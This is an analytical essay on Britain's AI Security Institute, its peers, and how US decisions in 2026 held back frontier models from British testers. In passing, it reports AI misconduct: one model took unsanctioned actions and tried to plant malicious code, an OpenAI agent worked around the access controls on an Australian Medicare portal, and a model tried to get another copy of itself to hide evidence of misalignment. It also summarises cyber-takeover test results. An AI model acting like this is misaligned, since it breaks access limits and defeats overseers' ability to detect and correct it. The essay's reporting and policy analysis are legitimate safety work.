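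Funding has not solved AISI's pay problem. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000. The lowest salary in METR's advertisement for evaluation staff is almost 50% higher, at $286,000, and The New York Times reported that many at AISI had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Some of them call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay for their whole careers.

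AISI made its best-known software, Inspect, freely available in April 2024. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a "solver" that sets the prompts and tools the model receives, and a scorer that marks the result. Inspect runs the test on any model the evaluator can access and saves the transcripts. AISI has added tools for isolating agents and for experiments on how to oversee agents that may be untrustworthy. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools. Nobody can take this software away from Britain, but it gives Britain little advantage because everyone else has it too. A stock of difficult tests is harder to maintain, because tests quickly become too easy as models improve.

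The AI Security Institute's *About* page also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power, which is the value of the whole national programme, not of AISI's share. This computing power is useful for running open-weight models and for AISI's own experiments, but much less useful for testing closed models, which normally run on the developer's servers.

Secure facilities and intelligence links let an institute test for dangers it cannot discuss in public. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) lists all of them as partners in a research laboratory on AI and national security. AISI also has a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Beaumont came from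 GCHQ, where he had been chief AI officer. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot judge how good that research is.

AISI announced an office in San Francisco in May 2024. It wanted to recruit there and to be near the developers, most of which are headquartered in or around the city.

### What AISI has found

By the end of 2025 the British government had voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere that included commitments to work with AISI, and Microsoft followed in May 2026. AISI has tested more than 30 models. But developers do not tell its researchers how they train the leading models, so AISI has had less access to training information than METR and Apollo now have at OpenAI.

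The access was still enough for a useful test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and it published its results six days later. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* began with a series of "capture-the-flag" hacking challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025.

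The second test was an attack on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model had up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI and CAISI later used the same network to test Kimi K3.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full takeovers in ten attempts |
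|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – |

Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the later checkpoint's six do not prove that it had improved. Results on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, are better evidence. The April version could not complete it, but the AI Security Institute reported in May that the later checkpoint had solved it in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so an institute that tests each model once will miss improvements of this kind.

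Both networks are easier targets than most real ones because they have no defenders and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in, but did not claim to know how it would fare against well-defended ones.

In the exploit benchmark, Kimi K3 had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It gained full control in none of the 41 cases, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 could still be more dangerous to the public because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, whereas the testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to get their results.

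The clearest case of AISI changing a product predates these tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release, according to the think tank CEPA. The record for 2026 is less complete; for instance, AISI could not properly test OpenAI's fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July that the developers' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none by CAISI. The AI minister told Parliament that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" before release (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), which seems to be true when the developer agrees that the problem needs fixing.

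### Acting on a finding

A state can respond to a dangerous result by making the developer change the model or by protecting itself against the model. Britain can get a model changed only if the developer agrees. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that in August Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law requiring tests.

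Britain is much freer to protect itself. AISI published its Mythos Preview results with advice on basic security from the NCSC. In a series of government exercises, staff used frontier AI to find more than 400 software flaws in public systems, which the government then patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI and the NCSC will help develop ways to contain AI agents that get out of control. The October Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to such incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Ministers also plan to amend a cyber security bill to make organisations report serious incidents and near misses.

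These measures depend on findings reaching the people who can use them. AISI has close links to ministers and the security agencies but has been slower to deal with Parliament. In a letter of 7 September to AISI's new director, Henry de Zoete, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

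### The American, European and other institutes

CAISI has better access than AISI but much less money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and received the same amount in each of the two previous years. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and provide $20 million, but he thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

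By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, experts from other agencies take part, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings. CAISI also has skilled staff. In 2025 they found an attack that could take over a user's ChatGPT Agent session about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

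Politics has weakened the centre more than lack of skill has. In April the White House removed its new director after four days. The next director resigned within months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, though the joint report on Kimi K3 appeared in July. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government can also ignore its own institute's findings. Transformer reported that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the administration's decisions about Mythos and Fable.

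The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers and relies most openly on contractors. It issued a €9.08 million tender for technical help with monitoring compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender has six lots, averaging about €1.5 million each, and five of them cover particular risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control, manipulation, and harms to society.

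METR has a contract to support the Office's methods for assessing loss of control, and says the contract provides a small part of its income. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had also hired EquiStamp, an American company that stress-tests AI, and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the field's progress. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the Office chose a consortium led by the American non-profit FAR.AI. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium will supply descriptions of how an attack might happen, benchmarks, and assessments of frontier models. Its members include the French organisation SaferAI and the British organisation GovAI. Another member, SecureBio, had earlier won a similar contract from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026), so the US and the EU are buying biological tests from the same small non-profit.

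| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year, before the new £120 million | $10 million a year | €9.08 million in total for outside technical help |
| Who does the technical work | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's staff, with experts from other agencies | Officials, with contractors who build tests and assess models |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, including classified testing | Can demand access to models on the EU market |
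| Power to make a developer change a model | None | None | Can fine developers and restrict models |

Hiring contractors for their expertise is a sensible way for a new regulator to start. The Office will keep some capacity when the contracts end if the contractors hand over tests and train officials to run and interpret them. If they deliver only reports, it will have to hire them again for the next generation of models.

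Canada and Japan have smaller institutes. Canada's opened in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years, so AISI receives several times as much in six months as Canada's institute does in a year. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside a government agency that promotes information technology, and it has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming. Both institutes belong to the international network and can learn from its joint exercises. But neither received Mythos Preview when AISI did, and shared methods are of limited use to an institute without a model to test. AISI has also signed an agreement with Australia's new institute to share research findings, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June 2026.

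### What Britain could call on in a dispute

Whether an organisation is part of Britain's national capacity depends less on its having a British address than on whether ministers could direct its work during a dispute, and whether a developer or a foreign government could stop it. The dispute might be with a company that refused to share its next model, or with the US government, which reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from British testers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

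AISI passes the first half of this test easily, because ministers set its priorities and Parliament pays for it. A developer or a foreign government could stop it testing closed models before release, but it could still test open-weight models, analyse the results it already had and advise the security agencies. The public computers would keep working, although the largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, runs on chips from the American company Nvidia, and Britain would need American suppliers to expand it.

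Ministers cannot, however, order AISI's staff to stay. Developers can offer them far more money, and rival employers can hire them even when there is no dispute. CEPA reports that Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, is now founding a company in San Francisco. Jade Leung, who built much of AISI's technical work, gave up the full-time post of chief technology officer in September 2026 for personal reasons and became its part-time vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Neither left for a developer, but a team of about 100 people can lose a scarce skill when one or two leave.

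Former advisers can also go to developers. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In a letter to Narayan, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest (*AI safety and ARIA governance* inquiry, 2026). AISI's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, avoided a similar conflict by selling his stake in Anthropic after joining AISI.

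Apollo Research is a harder case. CEPA still describes it as headquartered in London. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, which can legally weigh a public mission against profit. It raised money from investors to develop its monitoring products. It also reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission first. If the board grows to six, it will reserve a second seat for such a director.

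That mission is to reduce extreme risks from AI. It may often suit the British government, but the director has no duty to Britain. By May the company had three people in San Francisco and hoped to have at least ten by the end of the year, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). It was also about to open an office in Washington in response to growing interest from the American government.

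Britain could still hire Apollo, whose London researchers could teach AISI a good deal about scheming. But ministers could not order Apollo to take the work, and Apollo could not share its access at OpenAI, which covers only the agreed models and questions. Apollo also needs developers' permission for its main research, so it would hesitate to help a government in a dispute with one of them.

Faculty is less likely to help in a dispute with Anthropic or Washington. It is a British company with British staff and a long record of government work, and it would no doubt accept further contracts in ordinary times. But its managers answer to its owner, Accenture, which would have strong reasons to stay out of such a dispute because it is a business partner of both Anthropic and OpenAI and does a great deal of business with the American government.

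The new AI Biosecurity Lab shows that even a public body can be only partly under national control. The British government is putting £100 million into it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models. If either company fell out with the government, Britain would keep the building, the scientists and the data, but the lab could lose models it had designed its work around.

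## How the United States held back models from British testers in 2026

For its first two and a half years, AISI received American models whenever their developers agreed to share them. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could overrule a developer's decision, and by September AISI did not have a model it would normally have tested.

### The June order on foreign nationals

On 2 June the White House published an executive order on frontier AI. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, developers would voluntarily give the US government a preview of certain models before any other "trusted partner" sees them. The threshold for which models qualify is classified.

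A week later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public model in the same class as its restricted Mythos models. A government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before release. Anthropic also named AISI among the testers who had spent weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

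Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, but said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety and that the administration had imposed the limits "reluctantly", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

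On 26 June the Commerce Department let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restriction completely, according to a letter from five senators, the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). AISI had Mythos 5 by 25 July, when it began the cyber tests in which the model attacked real people's projects.

The administration also began to intervene before release. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 25 June 2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios called this the first request of its kind. In their 3 August letter, the senators complained of an "ad hoc and unpredictable" approach and asked how the administration would avoid disrupting allies' access.

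### Mythos 5.1 and the letter to Parliament

On 1 September Anthropic released two versions of its next model, the public Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1. According to AWS (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 retains its full cyber and biology capabilities. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

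The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons on 9 September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

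AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, officially confirmed this in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI was in daily contact with developers, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

De Zoete also argued that AISI's relationships let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", as Mint reported. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to track how capable the best models are. It is a weaker one if the aim is to assess safety, because models of similar ability can behave very differently. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 took far more unsanctioned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI could not have learned from testing Astra whether Mythos 5.1 had the same tendency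 as Mythos 5.

### The reported White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners. The official also defended the request by saying that the developers were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

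A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment, and the White House did not reply. The British government's public statement, quoted by Business Standard, said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, but did not address the request. The account is fairly credible because it has sources in two governments, but no one has confirmed it on the record.

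Politico also reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, citing Mythos 5.1 (recounted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That inference is plausible, but it is unclear when the White House made the request, so Anthropic may have decided to limit Mythos 5.1 before receiving it.

The report was badly timed for Burnham, who had met Trump in New York on 22 September while promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. The same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* called AISI's reported lack of access to the new models its second setback that month. But ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

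### The return of access

Britain lobbied both the US government and the developers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of leading AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Telegraph reported that the White House changed its position after Narayan's lobbying, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

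In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had said on 30 September that it would withhold Argon from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). AISI was therefore testing a model that ordinary British users could not get.

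Narayan said the government had been working to "retain" AISI's access to the most powerful models before release, which implies that AISI never lost it. But Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, described the reversal of an American policy that had required White House approval first. The two governments may have agreed on a compromise in which AISI tests every model before release but after American reviewers, which is the sequence described in the June executive order.

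Argon, the example given, is a Google model, and Politico's report did not name Google. Google's cooperation therefore does not show that Anthropic and OpenAI had handed over the models they were reportedly holding back. Narayan did not name the other models under test. Asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest generation.

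On 23 October AISI published further research on the older Mythos 5, examining why the model had tried to plant malicious code during the July tests (AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)). It remains unclear whether AISI has tested Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, or whether it had access to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November before customers did.

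### How long AISI waited

The dates allow only rough estimates, because neither government has said on which day AISI received each model.

| Model | Start of the wait | End of the wait | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 12 June, US directive | 26 June for trusted partners; 30 June for everyone | 14 to 18 days |
| Fable 5 | 12 June, US directive | 30 June, restriction lifted | 18 days |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, release | 12 October, if AISI received it by then | About 41 days, or longer |
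| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September, release | 12 October, if AISI received early-access versions by then | About 20 days, or longer |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, limited release | 12 October, testing under way | 12 days at most |

The table omits GPT-6 Astra because AISI tested it before release. AISI may also have tested Argon before release, since the institute could have started work at any time before Narayan's speech.

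The wait for Mythos 5.1 included 29 working days, more than the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice treats as enough for most complete evaluations. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. If it keeps to that pace, a tester who starts 41 days late will miss about half the time before the next version.

Counting from the release date also understates the loss, because AISI normally starts testing before release, when a developer can still fix a weakness without exposing any customer to it. Even if AISI had received Mythos 5.1 on 2 September, it would have missed that chance.

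### Testing the public version

From 1 September, Fable 5.1 was on general sale, so AISI could use it without anyone's permission. Like any customer, it could measure how well the model wrote code or carried out long tasks. It could also attack the safeguards, and any jailbreak it found would matter, because criminals would face the same safeguards.

An ordinary account is much less useful for measuring how dangerous the underlying model is. Fable 5.1 blocks some high-risk work in cyber security and science, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer of these restrictions, according to TechSpot. If Fable fails to break into a simulated network, the model may lack the skill or the safeguards may have stopped it. Suppose a model can complete 70% of a set of hacking tasks, but its filters block 60% of attempts regardless of the task. The tester would see a success rate of 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%, the same as for an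 unfiltered model that can complete only 28% of the tasks. The tester could leave out the attempts that were visibly blocked, but in practice filters block the most dangerous tasks most often, so the remaining sample would include too few of them.

AISI avoided this problem in July by testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the developers' filters switched off, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. Only the developer can arrange that. Tests of Fable 5.1 could therefore give AISI a minimum estimate of Mythos 5.1's capabilities, but could not show how the less restricted version behaved when free to attack.

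If Anthropic had not released Fable 5.1, AISI would have had even less to work with. When a model is restricted to approved partners, other testers cannot buy public access or download the weights, so they cannot query it at all. They have to rely on what the developer and its partners choose to publish.

### Competing explanations

The US official defended the request by saying that American systems needed to be secured first and that the developers are American. The security argument fits a model like Mythos 5.1, which can find weaknesses in software that hospitals, banks and governments use. An organisation that gets such a model early can repair its own systems before others learn how to attack them. The concern was topical because Australia had disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

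The official's claim that the policy covered every new frontier model is harder to accept, because AISI had tested Fable 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra around the start of September, both before release. The claim could still be true if American reviewers had finished with those models first, but the administration has not published the security framework that would settle the matter. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that groups from the left and the right have asked the administration to release the framework.

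A short American head start also does not explain why AISI was still waiting for Mythos 5.1 in late September, more than three weeks after American organisations had begun to use it. Reviewers may just have been slow, since the US testing centre had little money and no permanent head. The security argument is even weaker for Opus 5.5. Once Anthropic was selling that model, keeping a special version from AISI would have hindered British testers but done little to stop an attacker.

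Anthropic also had its own reasons to be careful. In June it had lost two products worldwide within hours of receiving a government letter, which gave it a strong commercial interest in avoiding another dispute. It might also have hesitated to give AISI a more capable Mythos so soon after the July incident, although no report cites that as a reason. Developers do restrict models without being ordered to, as Google did with Argon. But caution about misuse would not normally lead a company to admit only American organisations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the US government. Commercial caution is therefore a better explanation for why Anthropic would comply with a request than for where the restriction came from.

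British officials told the Financial Times that the treatment of Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. There is some evidence of a pattern. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*, from the Dutch technology site Tweakers, reported that the EU's cyber security agency obtained Mythos 5 only after a three-month delay, and that both Anthropic and the US government had earlier restricted Mythos.

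The evidence suggests that the administration wants American agencies and companies to get frontier models first, and decides case by case how long allies should wait. "Protectionist" is probably the wrong word for this, because protectionism shields domestic firms from foreign competitors, and AISI does not compete with Anthropic or OpenAI. The administration also lifted the June restriction after 18 days and appears to have relented in October after a few weeks of lobbying, which would be odd if it had decided to keep frontier models in the United States. Security is enough to explain the wait for Mythos 5.1, but it does not justify leaving the length of the wait undefined.

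## Does reliance on American auditors weaken allied governments?

While AISI waited for Mythos 5.1, it had its own staff, tests and computers, but they were of little use without the model. A government can thus do its own auditing and still depend on the United States. Discussions of the problem often run together three kinds of dependence:

- **On American models.** A country's hospitals, banks and ministries use models from American companies, or face attackers who use them.
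- **On American auditors.** The government relies on American organisations to find out how dangerous those models are.
- **On American permission.** The US government can decide whether the country's users and testers get a model at all.

A country can remove any one of these dependencies and still have the other two. Britain has done more than most allies to reduce its dependence on auditors by building AISI, but it still went without a model in September. If the US government promised never to interfere with allied testing again, Anthropic or OpenAI could still decline to share a model, and a country without a testing institute would still need someone else to test the model. If every British hospital switched to an open-weight model, nobody could withdraw it, but someone would have to check that it was safe, and criminals could still use American models to attack the hospitals.

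An open-weight model also needs computers to run on. In a July 2026 briefing to MPs, University of Oxford researchers estimated that the UK hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only around 0.1% (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). Even if both figures are shares of the world total, Britain controls only about a fortieth of what it hosts. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, said foreign cloud companies own and operate most of the rest through a "control plane", the software that manages the machines. If those companies or their governments restricted access, servers in Britain could become unusable.

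These figures matter more for using AI than for auditing it. A health service that ran its own models would need a lot of computing power every day, but more British computers would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. The Oxford researchers treat access to frontier models as a separate weakness, and cite the June suspension of Anthropic's models as evidence of how quickly access can change.

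### The argument in six steps

The argument against relying on American auditors has five premises and a conclusion. "Leverage" here means anything that gives a developer or a foreign government a reason to grant a state the access it requests.

1. Allied governments must judge the risks of the models that people use on their territory.
2. Companies under American jurisdiction build the leading models.
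3. Most auditors with deep access are American, or work under contracts that American developers set.
4. Washington or the developer can cut off both the models and the auditors.
5. An audit made for someone else may skip an ally's questions, such as the risk to its own infrastructure, or may withhold the evidence.
6. So an ally without its own audit capacity and leverage cannot reliably judge those risks.

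### Whether an ally has to judge for itself

If anything, the first premise is too narrow, because a model can do damage in a country where nobody uses it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine worked around the access controls on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and wrote files onto an internal server. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The harm was slight because the portal held only aggregate statistics, but an Australian ban on OpenAI's products would not have prevented the break-in.

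A government could accept responsibility for such risks and still leave the testing to others. If METR finds that a model can run autonomously for hours, that finding holds in London as well as in San Francisco. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they do not want the world to rely entirely on governments to be expert and agile enough. American courts may also help allies. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. Any evidence that becomes public in that case will be available to Australia free of charge.

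For decades European aviation regulators largely accepted the US Federal Aviation Administration's judgement of American aircraft, which spared them years of repeated work. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, Britain and the European Union grounded the aircraft a day before the Americans did. The EU's regulator then did its own review of the design before allowing the aircraft to fly again. It could do so because it had legal authority over European operations and employed engineers able to disagree with the American ones.

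An ally could treat AI audits the same way, accepting most while keeping enough expertise to recognise one it should reject. That takes far fewer people than repeating every audit. But European regulators could ground an aircraft already flying over Europe, and an ally has no comparable power over a model running inside a company in California.

### What an ally can test without permission

Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the concentration of AI development in a few overseas jurisdictions may create vulnerabilities for national security, according to the UK Defence Journal. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, has an American owner. An order worded like the June directive to Anthropic, which covered the company's own foreign employees, could cut off DeepMind's British researchers from their own models.

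An allied government can still do much testing without anyone's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". A British or Japanese team could have done the same work. Anyone can also test the public versions of American models.

This is the best reply to the whole argument, and it covers most of the models that people in allied countries use, but not the models behind the worst incidents of 2026. An unreleased prototype was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent in the Medicare portal was taking part in a test inside OpenAI. Customers also cannot see what has gone wrong inside the developer. According to METR (2026), the incidents that OpenAI reported to its outside testers before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol included a model trying to get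 another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

### Contracts matter more than nationality

Most organisations able to audit frontier models are American, but their nationality explains less than the third premise implies. Apollo Research began in London, and six of its staff are now spending four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They work under restrictions much like those on the American assessors. An auditor's ownership can also change quickly. Faculty, which had worked with AISI, was an independent British company until Accenture bought it in January for about $1 billion, according to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

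A British auditor who cannot see a model is usually worse placed to assess it than an American auditor who can. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists access to information among the main challenges for firms that assess AI, along with quality, skills and innovation. METR has published conclusions about the internal agents of four American developers, which gave the British government information it had no power to demand. If METR stopped publishing, Britain would know less about these companies without becoming more independent of them.

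An auditor's nationality matters in two opposing ways. An American auditor is more likely to keep its access in a dispute, because the June directive applied only to foreign nationals. But a British auditor is easier for Britain to use, because the government can clear its staff to see classified information about British networks and British courts can enforce duties against it. On balance, the third premise would be stronger if it left out nationality and said that nearly every private auditor with deep access has that access on terms the developer agreed to and can decline to renew.

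### How far an alliance protects access

The events of 2026 showed that the US government can cut allies off from models. There is less evidence that it can cut them off from auditors. There is no public report of it ordering a private auditor out of a company, though it did stop its own testing centre from publishing assessments. A developer can also end an auditor's access without a government order, by letting the contract expire.

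In July, two months before AISI missed Mythos 5.1, the Commons science committee warned in a report on science diplomacy that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for important technologies. The committee cited the limits on Anthropic's models and later ones on OpenAI's, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

Defenders of the alliance can point out that Britain regained its access. Britain and the United States share intelligence, have tested a Chinese model together, and both work with OpenAI on security. An American official who learned of a plot to attack British hospitals would almost certainly warn London. The reversal in October suggests that British objections have some influence in Washington. But The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described it as a change that let developers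 share models with Britain without coming into conflict with the administration, so Washington still decided whether Britain got access.

Allies cooperate most easily against a danger they share, such as a terrorist with a biological weapon, and have less reason to cooperate when one of them gains from secrecy. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep quiet about a software flaw so that they can exploit it, and the United States and Britain both have formal procedures for deciding when to do so. If an American agency learned of a flaw in software used mainly abroad, it would have to weigh the danger to foreign hospitals against the flaw's value for spying. Britain would have no vote in that decision, though the agency might well choose to warn the hospitals.

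Smaller allies can turn to Britain instead. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer work between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. They want to share testing methods and knowledge of what advanced systems can do, which would give Norway a non-American source of advice. However, AISI's knowledge of closed models also depends on American cooperation, so a single decision in Washington could deprive both countries of that knowledge.

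### Questions that an audit for someone else may miss

A model's skill at breaking into a particular program is the same in every country. The danger to each country also depends on how many of its hospitals use the program, how quickly they install updates and what they connect it to. An American auditor can measure the skill for every country, but has little reason to investigate how British hospitals maintain their computers.

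Government testers have national priorities too. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2025 the US government refocused its testing centre on national security, with a mandate that includes looking for hidden flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. That work is appropriate for an American agency, but it does not cover British infrastructure. The White House Accord also does not entitle allies to copies of the private audits it calls for.

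Some of the missing questions concern how people use a model after they buy it. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, argues that Britain needs authority to audit the hundreds of AI systems already used in NHS trusts, welfare offices and councils, where access depends on the vendor's consent. Suppose a hospital gives a well-tested model permission to alter prescriptions. An audit at the developer's headquarters would not show whether the hospital should have given that permission. Britain can find out without a frontier auditor, because the hospital is in Britain and its managers can explain what they connected the model to.

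Repeating entire audits in every country would waste scarce experts' time. CEPA describes the many national and international efforts as a "cacophony", and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China now have their own institutes too. The 48 reviews a year needed to cover six developers would occupy about 46 full-time specialists. If each of the ten members of the international network of AI institutes did all 48 separately, they would need about 460 people in total, probably more than the whole specialist workforce. If they instead shared the reviews and each spent only four person-weeks per review on its own questions, the extra work would take 48 × 10 × 4 = 1,920 person-weeks, or about 42 people across all ten.

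Other industries divide auditing between private auditors and public bodies according to the stakes. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence on the security of radio devices, and public bodies check only the auditors. In aviation, where a mistake can kill hundreds of people, public bodies help to design the audits, collect evidence and judge it. Frontier AI looks more like aviation, because much of the information is sensitive and a failure could harm people who never bought the product.

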